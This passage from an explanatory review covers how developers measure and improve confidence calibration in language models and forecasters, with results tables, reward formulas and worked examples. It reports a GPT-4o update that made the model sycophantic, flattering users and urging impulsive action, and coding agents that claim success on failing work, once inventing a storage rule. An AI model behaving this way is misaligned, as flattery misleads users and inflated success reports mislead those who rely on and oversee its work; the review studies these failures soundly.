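Another approach is to estimate confidence from agreement among repeated answers. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives "1912" seven times, its confidence in 1912 is 0.7. This figure tends to be slightly too high, because the most common answer in a small sample may be ahead partly by chance. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoided this by drawing 50 answers to each question, then using half to pick the most common answer and the other half to measure how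 often it came up.

Researchers score all these kinds of confidence the same way. They grade each answer against a reference, pair the result (1 or 0) with the confidence, and calculate the ECE or the Brier score. The table shows some of Wang and colleagues' results on SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions).

| Model and question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement |
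|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SimpleQA | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SimpleQA | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.345 |
| GPT-5.4, Humanity's Last Exam | 10.1% | 0.680 | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam | 20.5% | 0.456 | 0.440 |

Agreement among a model's repeated answers had a lower error than its stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The comparison is slightly unfair to stated confidence because answers given without a confidence number were counted as 100% confident. Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA was one of the exceptions. Its most common answer made up about 83% of its attempts on average but was right only 48% of the time. A model can consistently make the same mistake, so agreement does not show that an answer is correct.

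Which method is better also depends on the model. In one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.025 for stated confidence and 0.090 for agreement among ten answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.117 and 0.075. An operator should test both methods on its own questions, though measuring agreement this way means paying for ten answers to each question.

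A developer with access to a model's internal activity can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to estimate whether an answer is right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that probes on forecasting questions were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. But probes must be trained on questions with known outcomes, and for two of the models, the researchers trained each probe on 11,835 answers to 3,945 such questions.

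### What comes back from ordinary use

| What comes back | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether this user liked the answer | Whether the answer was true, and what users who left no rating thought |
| Edits to a draft | Whether the user wanted different text | Whether the edits corrected errors or only the style |
| Accepted code | Whether a developer chose to use it | Whether it works |
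| Passed tests | Whether the tested behaviour works | Whether anything else works |
| A later revert (someone undoes the change) | Whether the team still wanted the change | Whether the code was faulty or the plans changed |
| A reopened support ticket | Whether this customer came back with the problem | Whether the customers who stayed silent had theirs solved |

User ratings may barely change when accuracy drops sharply. Suppose users rate 90% of true answers positively and 80% of false ones, because the false ones are just as fluent. If the share of true answers falls from 70% to 50%, the share of positive ratings falls only from 87% to 85%.

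Reopened tickets are a more direct measure of whether problems were solved, but a customer who doesn't reopen a ticket may simply have given up. Suppose a support assistant closes 1,000 tickets, gives each a 92% chance of being solved, and customers reopen 80. The assistant looks perfectly calibrated. The company then phones 100 of the customers who didn't reopen their tickets and finds that 15 still have the problem. If the same rate holds for all 920 such customers, about 138 more problems remain unsolved, and the true success rate is about 78%.

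The assistant's 92% is still a good estimate of the chance that a customer won't reopen a ticket, and the company can check whether each ticket was reopened. Reading it as the chance that the problem is solved is a mistake. A team that tracks reverts also has to choose a period, such as 90 days, and wait until it has passed before counting a change as "not reverted".

### When OpenAI trained on approval

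Developers are tempted to train on user ratings because they are plentiful and cost little to collect. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

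OpenAI had tested the update before release. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

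The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the training had rewarded. A confidence score fitted to those ratings would have had the same weakness.

The update changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. An operator can use negative ratings to find failures without treating positive ones as evidence that an answer is true.

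### Passed tests and claims of success

Coding assistants get much better feedback. A test takes minutes, and its result doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased. But if an agent writes its own tests, they can contain the same misunderstanding as its code, so researchers usually score agents on tests that the agents can't see.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimated with actual success on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent had written a change, a second agent running on the same model read it and estimated the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the changes passed the hidden tests. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

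Estimates made during the work were no more informative. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Ordinary recalibration reduced GPT's ECE much further, to 0.01. However, GPT's estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so most of the corrected probabilities must be close to the base rate of 35%. A team could trust these probabilities on average, but they would be little help in deciding which changes to inspect.

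Running an agent several times doesn't solve the problem either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 programming tasks. The model submitted a change every time, and 44% of the changes passed the project's tests. All five attempts failed on 19 of the tasks, and these attempts tended to contain the same wrong fix, so their agreement would have looked like evidence that the fix was correct.

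Many coding agents report success without giving a probability, and a user may reasonably read this as near certainty. An operator can log these reports and compare them with later outcomes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) offers a workable definition of a success claim, in which the agent reports success in one of its last three messages and does not hedge in the final one. The paper separately counts the claims where the agent's own last test run had also passed.

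An agent's report of success is least informative where tests cover only part of the job. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gave an agent tasks in business software. Badly formed code produced an error message, but a poor business decision usually didn't, and the agent almost always reported success. In one case it invented a rule that damaged LED boards must be stored in a fridge and wrote working code based on it. The paper suggests that training is partly responsible, because agents get so much feedback on whether their code runs that they learn to treat running code as success.

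### Why all-or-nothing rewards teach confident guessing

Developers often train models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues explain that this encourages guessing, because "I don't know" always earns 0 and an answer with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Nine of the ten popular language-model tests they examined also gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

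They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question. For example, a model might be told to answer only if it is more than 90% sure, with 1 point for a correct answer, minus 9 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". A model with a 60% chance of being right would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 90%. This scoring rewards a model for abstaining when it isn't sure enough, but doesn't require it to state a probability.

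Damani and colleagues developed a training method that does. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term is a Brier penalty. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model outputs a confidence of 0.6, the penalty is 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one, which averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it outputs 1.0, the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, which averages 0.40. The all-or-nothing reward averages 0.6 in both cases.

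The first term rewards the model for answering correctly. If the reward were only the Brier penalty, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With both terms, a calibrated answer with probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most.

The Brier penalty works here because it cannot exceed 1. With an unbounded logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would score −0.07 on average (0.6 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.67), while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. A logarithmic reward is safe for training on public events because the model doesn't choose which event to forecast.

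Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs to create uncertainty. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with all-or-nothing training, where the researchers simply asked the model for its confidence afterwards.

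| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, all-or-nothing | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, all-or-nothing | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics sets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five unfamiliar question sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

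RLCR greatly reduced overconfidence on familiar tasks with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks it roughly halved the calibration error, but the remaining error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still too large for anyone to treat the stated confidence as accurate.

After all-or-nothing training on HotpotQA, the model's expected calibration error on that dataset fell from 0.53 to 0.37, as accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On unfamiliar question sets, its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

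A developer can also leave the assistant unchanged and train a second model to predict whether its answers are right. The best such classifier in the HotpotQA experiment had an ECE of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones, close to RLCR's results. This approach needs the same graded answers, though, and the operator has to run two large models instead of one.

### How calibrated current models are

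In 2026 measurements, recent models were still mostly overconfident, by amounts that depended heavily on the task. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a demanding benchmark, and found them all overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with an average confidence 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy and an ECE of 0.108. The largest gap was 59.6 points.

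In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In one condition, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct. A person assigned to review only the low-confidence answers would have received almost none.

OpenAI's GPT-6 models were overconfident too when judging whether text contained hallucinations (plausible but false statements). *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.157 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.187 for GPT-6 Luna. Calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model. On one type of hallucination, Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.

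ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 slightly older models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were impossible to answer without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score from guessing at random and stating 25% every time. Since the Brier score also rewards discrimination, this is not a ranking of calibration alone.

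Overconfidence was also severe in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They excluded 13 for reasons such as an unclear statement or an existing solution. The model's average estimate for the other 87 was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

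Having to find 100 such problems may have pushed the estimates up. They were still useful for choosing what to work on, since the model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. Solving nine open problems is also remarkable, and a model can be very valuable to mathematicians even if it fails to solve most of the problems it attempts.

Recalibration can remove much of this overconfidence where graded answers exist, but a low ECE can be misleading. *Confidence Comes from Experience* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.076 and an AUROC of 0.809. Replacing each score with the observed accuracy for its confidence range cut the ECE to 0.004 but also cut the AUROC to 0.575, probably because many different scores became identical. Isotonic regression, a smoother correction, is the better choice for most operators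 because it reduced the ECE to 0.039 and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.807.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Developers can train for calibration only where they can grade answers, but many requests to assistants, such as those for advice, essays and plans, have no answer key. The RLCR study doesn't show whether calibration carries over to such work, because its unfamiliar tasks were all trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions with known answers.

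Even among gradable tasks, the improvement can be smaller for some than for others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured whether models were more confident on the question sets where they were more accurate. For one method, extra training before reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.619 to 0.976 on mathematics, but only from 0.548 to 0.643 on general reasoning.

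A confidence estimate may remain more reliable when the model changes than when the task changes. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, the companion model learned from one stage of the main model's training, and its expected calibration error (ECE) stayed between 0.092 and 0.119 when researchers applied it to other stages. That would help an operator who updates an assistant often, though a new outside model could differ from the old one much more than two stages of the same training differ from each other.

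The closest evidence on open-ended work shows little correlation between models' confidence and their accuracy. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* found no correlation between the two when instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) stated their confidence on long scientific questions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had models guess authors' ages from their writing, which is a matter of judgment. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both tasks had checkable right answers, so the evidence for work without them is weaker still.

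*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training with an automatic answer checker improved performance on open-ended tasks only up to a point. Further gains required a reward model, which can score responses without an answer key. Developers commonly train reward models on people's preferences, so a confidence estimate fitted to a reward model's scores could accurately predict approval without indicating whether the advice was sound.

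## What can be checked when no outcome arrives

Suppose a system has assigned a probability of 0.8 to each of 1,000 events, and none of them has resolved. The log of inputs and predictions is the same whether 800 of the events will happen or only 500, so no analysis of that log can measure the system's calibration.

Outcomes from older cases help only if the analyst assumes something about how the new cases relate to the old ones. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved this for accuracy. Let x stand for a case's inputs and y for its outcome. Suppose an analyst knows everything about the old cases, p_old(x, y), and everything about the new inputs, p_new(x). The analyst can work out the accuracy of any given model on the new cases if and only if some further assumption fixes

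p_new(y | x)

which is the chance of each outcome for each new input. Anyone who knew those chances could build the best possible predictor, so estimating a model's accuracy is, in general, as hard as building that predictor. The same reasoning applies to calibration.

For example, suppose a hospital has outcomes for 1,000 past patients, half of whom had a fever. A certain illness affected 400 of the 500 with a fever and 100 of the 500 without one, so a model that predicts an 80% chance of illness for patients with a fever and 20% for the rest is calibrated on these patients. This month 68% of patients have a fever, and no outcomes have arrived.

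Two explanations fit the hospital's data equally well. The hospital may be seeing a different mix of patients, while those with and without a fever are each as likely to be ill as before. Researchers call this covariate shift, and it leaves the model calibrated. Or there may be an outbreak, so the illness is more common but causes fever as often as before. This is called label shift. In the old data, 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones had a fever, so for 68% of patients to have one now, 80% must be ill (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The illness then affects 94% of patients with a fever and 50% of those without, so the model's 20% estimate for patients without a fever is 30 percentage points too low.

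Drift can also leave the inputs unchanged. Guan and colleagues give the example of new clinical guidelines that change the diagnosis for patients with the same features. Many monitoring tools only compare recent inputs with older ones. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) explain in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* that such tools can miss this kind of drift and can also raise an alarm over a harmless change in inputs.

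### Estimates that reuse old outcomes

If the hospital assumes covariate shift, it can reweight its old patients to match the new mix. Each old patient with a fever counts as 0.68/0.5 = 1.36 patients, and each one without counts as 0.64. The hospital can then calculate a Brier score or draw a reliability diagram from the weighted outcomes. If it assumes label shift, it weights by outcome instead, so ill patients count as 1.6 and healthy ones as 0.4. The hospital has to choose between the two sets of weights without knowing which assumption is true. Reweighting also fails if some new patients resemble nobody in the old data.

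A simpler method uses the model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. This assumes that the model is calibrated on the new cases, so the estimate can't be evidence of calibration. A variant starts from the accuracy on old cases and subtracts any fall in average confidence since then. It allows for overconfidence, but assumes that the amount hasn't changed.

Garg and colleagues developed a method that uses a confidence threshold to estimate a model's accuracy on new cases. Suppose the model was right on 85% of old cases. The method sets the threshold so that 85% of all the old cases are above it, say at a confidence of 0.6. If only 70% of the new cases are above 0.6, the estimated accuracy is 70%. An operator could subtract this figure from the model's average confidence on the new cases to estimate its overconfidence. This relies on the share of new cases above the threshold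 still matching the model's accuracy on them.

### Reading error from disagreement

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of image classifier twice on the same data, with different random starting values. On new images, the two versions disagreed about as often as each was wrong. In one experiment, the disagreement rate was 30.7% and the error rate was 33.7%. Disagreements can be counted without knowing the right answers, so this looks like a way to estimate error when no outcome arrives.

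The match between the disagreement rate and the error rate depends on calibration, however. Suppose that for every image in some group, 80% of training runs would produce a classifier that labels it "cat" and 20% would produce one that labels it "dog". Two randomly chosen classifiers disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the images. If 80% of the images are cats, a randomly chosen classifier is also wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them. If only half are cats, it is wrong on 50%, but the disagreement rate is still 32%.

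Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that, unless this condition is already known to hold, checking it requires outcomes. Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this makes the method circular. They show that the expected disagreement rate is the combined classifiers' own predicted error rate, so the method resembles using average confidence. When they tested 25 networks together, calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and was worse overall on images from a different source. The method is therefore least reliable in the cases an operator would worry about most. Kirsch and Gal accept that error and disagreement often rise together, but say that calibration doesn't explain why.

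### How far off the estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many kinds of drift. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The first four rows come from a collection of datasets with naturally occurring drift. For the last two, the researchers tested classifiers on subtypes of animals or objects that were missing from the training data.

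| New cases | Reweighting | Average confidence | Disagreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Microscope images of cells | 5.7 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Online comments | 10.8 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of animal | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of object | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

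The threshold method did best in every row, but its average error ranged from under 2 points to 20. An operator knows the model's average confidence exactly, so any error in the estimated accuracy becomes an equally large error in the estimated overconfidence. An estimate that may be off by 20 points can't show that a system is calibrated. These tests date from 2022 and used much smaller models than today's, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems, but the impossibility result applies to models of any size.

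### Contradictions prove a fault

If two models give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the right answer is. If they disagree on 30% of questions, their average error rate must therefore be at least 15%. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 took the same radiology exam twice, several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time, so at least 12.75% of its answers across the two attempts were wrong. If it had claimed 95% confidence throughout, the disagreement would have proved it overconfident. Agreement proves much less, because two models can make the same mistake.

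A coherence check tests whether a single system's probabilities contradict each other. Suppose a system gives an event a 0.7 probability of happening and, when asked separately, a 0.5 probability of not happening. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. Across 100 such pairs, the 200 probabilities average 0.6, but exactly 100 of the 200 predictions will come true. The expected calibration error must therefore be at least 0.1, whatever the outcomes. The check can't show which of the two probabilities is wrong.

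Forecasts can be checked for consistency with each other before any outcome is known. Some of the St. Louis weather forecasters failed such a check when they gave rain somewhere in an area a lower chance than rain at one point in it. A hospital can check that a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days is never higher than the predicted risk of dying within a year. A law firm can check that the predicted chances of a win, a loss and a settlement add up to 100%.

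Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such rules to forecasters built on eight language models. They measured each contradiction by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, whatever the outcome. For an event with probability a and its opposite with probability b, this is

profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

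The profit is zero if a and b add up to 1. It is about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.043 when they are 0.7 and 0.5. Repeated answers normally differ a little, so the researchers counted a check as failed only if the profit was at least 0.01.

They then tested whether forecasters that contradicted themselves more also had worse Brier scores once the questions resolved. The table gives the correlations for six of the ten rules on two sets of questions, one from forecasting websites and one generated from news articles. A positive correlation means forecasters that contradicted themselves more were also less accurate. The last column shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed each check on the website questions.

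| Rule | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| If A guarantees B, then B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| "A and B" falls within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
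| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | – |

The conditional rule in the fifth row predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but on the news questions, forecasters that broke the rule about opposites more tended to be more accurate. Because the study tested ten rules, the highest correlations are probably partly due to luck. Part of the relationship also exists because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with its Brier score, not far below those for all ten rules combined. The study tested few forecasters, all from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may not hold for current ones.

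Making a forecaster coherent doesn't reliably make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. It became more coherent on the rules they used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve on the other rules or in accuracy. This adjustment would change the 0.7 and 0.5 in the earlier example to about 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the pair's total squared error by 0.02 whatever happens. But if the event happens, the squared error of the forecast for the original question rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

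These checks are most useful for questions that won't resolve for years. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks built from questions about events up to 2028. Anyone can run these checks on a new forecaster straight away.

### Changes of mind that anyone could predict

If a forecaster says 60% today but expects to say 70% next week, they should say 70% now. A good forecaster's revisions should therefore be unpredictable. New evidence may move the probability up or down, but the expected change is zero.

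Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a test. For a series of probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the same event,

movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty reduction = p₁(1 − p₁) − pₙ(1 − pₙ)

For a forecaster who updates correctly, the two are equal on average. For example, the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

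Neither formula uses the outcome, so an operator can run the test before outcomes are known. For example, an AI system that updates its forecast of a court case with every filing could be tested long before the case ends. A forecast that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back, twice, has a movement of 0.36 and no reduction in uncertainty. One such forecast may reflect contradictory news, but if movement exceeds uncertainty reduction on average across many forecasts, that is evidence that the system overreacts.

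Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. Prices on a sports-betting exchange passed the test once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that were probably noise. An algorithm's predictions of baseball results moved slightly too little.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied a different version of the test to six language models, all now superseded. As each model reasoned about a question, a second model estimated the probability expressed in the first model's text. The researchers then measured the slope relating the starting probability to the change that followed. The slope should be zero, meaning that the starting probability doesn't predict the change. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to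 fall, so the model becomes surer of its first opinion. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 setups where a model reasoned step by step on its own. On questions with known answers, setups whose slopes were further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores.

Errors in reading the probabilities can distort both versions of the test. If someone misreads a 0.6 as 0.7, the next reading will probably be closer to 0.6, which looks like a predictable fall. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, simulated a perfectly rational forecaster and added such reading errors. The forecaster appeared to overreact, with a slope of −0.035. They corrected for this by using the reading before the starting one, whose error is unrelated to later errors, and the slope became 0.002. Reading errors push the slope down, so they can't explain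 the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

Akke et al. found that, even after the correction, five frontier models overreacted to the results of laboratory experiments the models had chosen. He et al. found that models underreacted, perhaps because they mostly tested models that were thinking a question over, not receiving new data. An operator can't assume either fault and has to test the system on its own task.

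The movement test can also miss problems. Augenblick and Rabin note that a forecaster who always moves from 50% to 75% would pass, because movement and uncertainty reduction are both 1/16, even though the change is completely predictable. Averaging the changes would catch this. A system that never changes its probabilities passes every version of the test. Revisions also don't show whether growing confidence is justified in a particular case. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that two forecasting agents became more confident on all three question sets as they did their research, but that higher confidence didn't always mean better forecasts, which the researchers could tell only from the outcomes.

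### Coherent and badly wrong

If a system clearly fails any of these checks after the operator allows for noise, something is wrong with its probabilities. Passing is weak evidence that they are right, because a system can pass every check and still be useless. Running many different checks helps. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites, rewording and weighted averages, but it fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

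Suppose a weather service has an excellent model for a rainy coastal city, but a database error sends its forecasts to a desert town. The chances of rain and no rain would still add up to 100%, and rain on both days of a weekend would never be more likely than rain on Saturday. The revisions would be unpredictable and their movement would match the reduction in uncertainty, because the forecasts are good for the coast. A second model connected to the same database would agree with the first. Yet on days with an 80% forecast, it might rain in the desert town 3% of the time. No analysis of the probabilities would expose the error, but a rain gauge in the town would expose it within a few weeks.

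## Substitute outcomes: experts, early signs, simulations and similar questions

When people can't observe the true outcome, they often score predictions against a substitute, such as an expert's verdict or an earlier event. A good score then shows that the system is calibrated for the substitute. It is evidence about calibration for the true outcome only if the two are closely related, and people can usually learn how closely only from cases where they observed both.

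### Expert verdicts on patients whose treatment stopped

Many people remain in a coma after doctors resuscitate them from a cardiac arrest. If recovery looks hopeless, the doctors and the family may stop life support. The patient dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. A model trained with all these deaths labelled as failures to recover will partly learn to predict when doctors and families stop life support.

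Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 international experts what would have happened to 1,431 patients if treatment had continued. The patients, all from one US hospital, had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Groups of three or four experts discussed each case by video with a presenter. Each expert then independently rated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive, on a seven-step scale from 0 to "more than 50%". The reviews took 1,032 hours of expert time.

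All the experts put the chance below 1% for 36.2% of the patients, and all put it at 1% or more for 15.9%. For the other 47.9%, some experts put it below 1% and others put it at 1% or more. Earlier research had found that clinicians consider 1% an important threshold.

Elmer and colleagues checked the experts in two ways that are worth copying. They repeated 34 cases at least a year later, and the experts typically gave the same answer. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The median rating for these was "more than 50%", and no expert chose a step below 25–50%. Because this test included only patients who had recovered, it can't show whether patients rated at 1% would have recovered 1% of the time or 10%. The experts had also trained without feedback on such patients, so they had little chance to discover that they were too pessimistic.

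*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these verdicts to test prediction models. Of the 2,497 patients, 1,068 had a known outcome (726 recovered and 342 didn't). For the remaining 1,429, treatment decisions or other fatal events had hidden the outcome. Each hidden case had three to five verdicts, which the researchers converted to probabilities and averaged. They scored models against the actual outcomes for the known cases and against these averages for the hidden ones. The table shows the results for three versions of a neural network.

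| Training | AUROC, known cases | Brier score, known cases | Average gap from experts, hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate adjustment towards the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong adjustment towards the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUROC hardly changed, so a hospital that looked only at discrimination would have thought the three versions equally good. The version trained on known outcomes gave the hidden patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. The strongly adjusted version nearly matched the experts, but on the known cases it scored far worse than the 0.218 a forecaster would get by giving everyone the base rate of 68%.

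One likely reason is that the models used only a few early facts, such as age and heart rhythm, while the experts also saw brain scans. The experts could therefore have had good reason to rate one patient much lower than another with the same model inputs. The experts may also have been too pessimistic. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and Shen and colleagues say that closer agreement with the experts doesn't mean a model has found the true probabilities.

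### Correcting a model that grades answers

Experts are expensive, so developers often have a language model grade another system's answers. More grading doesn't remove the grader's errors, but a small sample that people have checked can correct for them, through a method called prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = grader's rate − average of (grader's verdict − human verdict) on the checked sample

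Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers a confidence of 80%, and the grader marks 80% of them correct, so the system looks calibrated. People and the grader then both mark a separate random sample of 400 such answers. The grader marks 320 correct and people mark 280 correct, so the grader's rate is ten points too high. The corrected rate for the 10,000 answers is therefore 70%, and the system is overconfident.

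*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that the correction is unbiased for samples of any size and gives its variance. With n answers that only the grader marked and m that people checked too, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has a formula equivalent to

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (e − b²)/m

Here p is the grader's rate, b is its average error and e is the share of answers on which it disagrees with people. Suppose the grader wrongly passed 48 of the 400 answers that people checked and wrongly failed 8, so that e is 0.14. The margin of error is then 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.5 from the 400 human verdicts alone. Getting the same precision without the grader would take about 616 human verdicts.

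That is a useful saving, but people still do most of the checking. If the grader disagreed with them on more than about 21% of answers, including the grader would make this estimate less precise. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by adjusting how much weight the grader gets (*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, 2026). Most versions of the method also assume that earlier results did not affect which answers were chosen for checking.

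The correction adjusts the grader's results to match the judgments of the people who checked the sample, so it doesn't remove the error when both accept the same fluent but false answers. Each point on the reliability diagram also needs its own checked sample, because a grader may mark confident answers more leniently.

### Early signs of a later outcome

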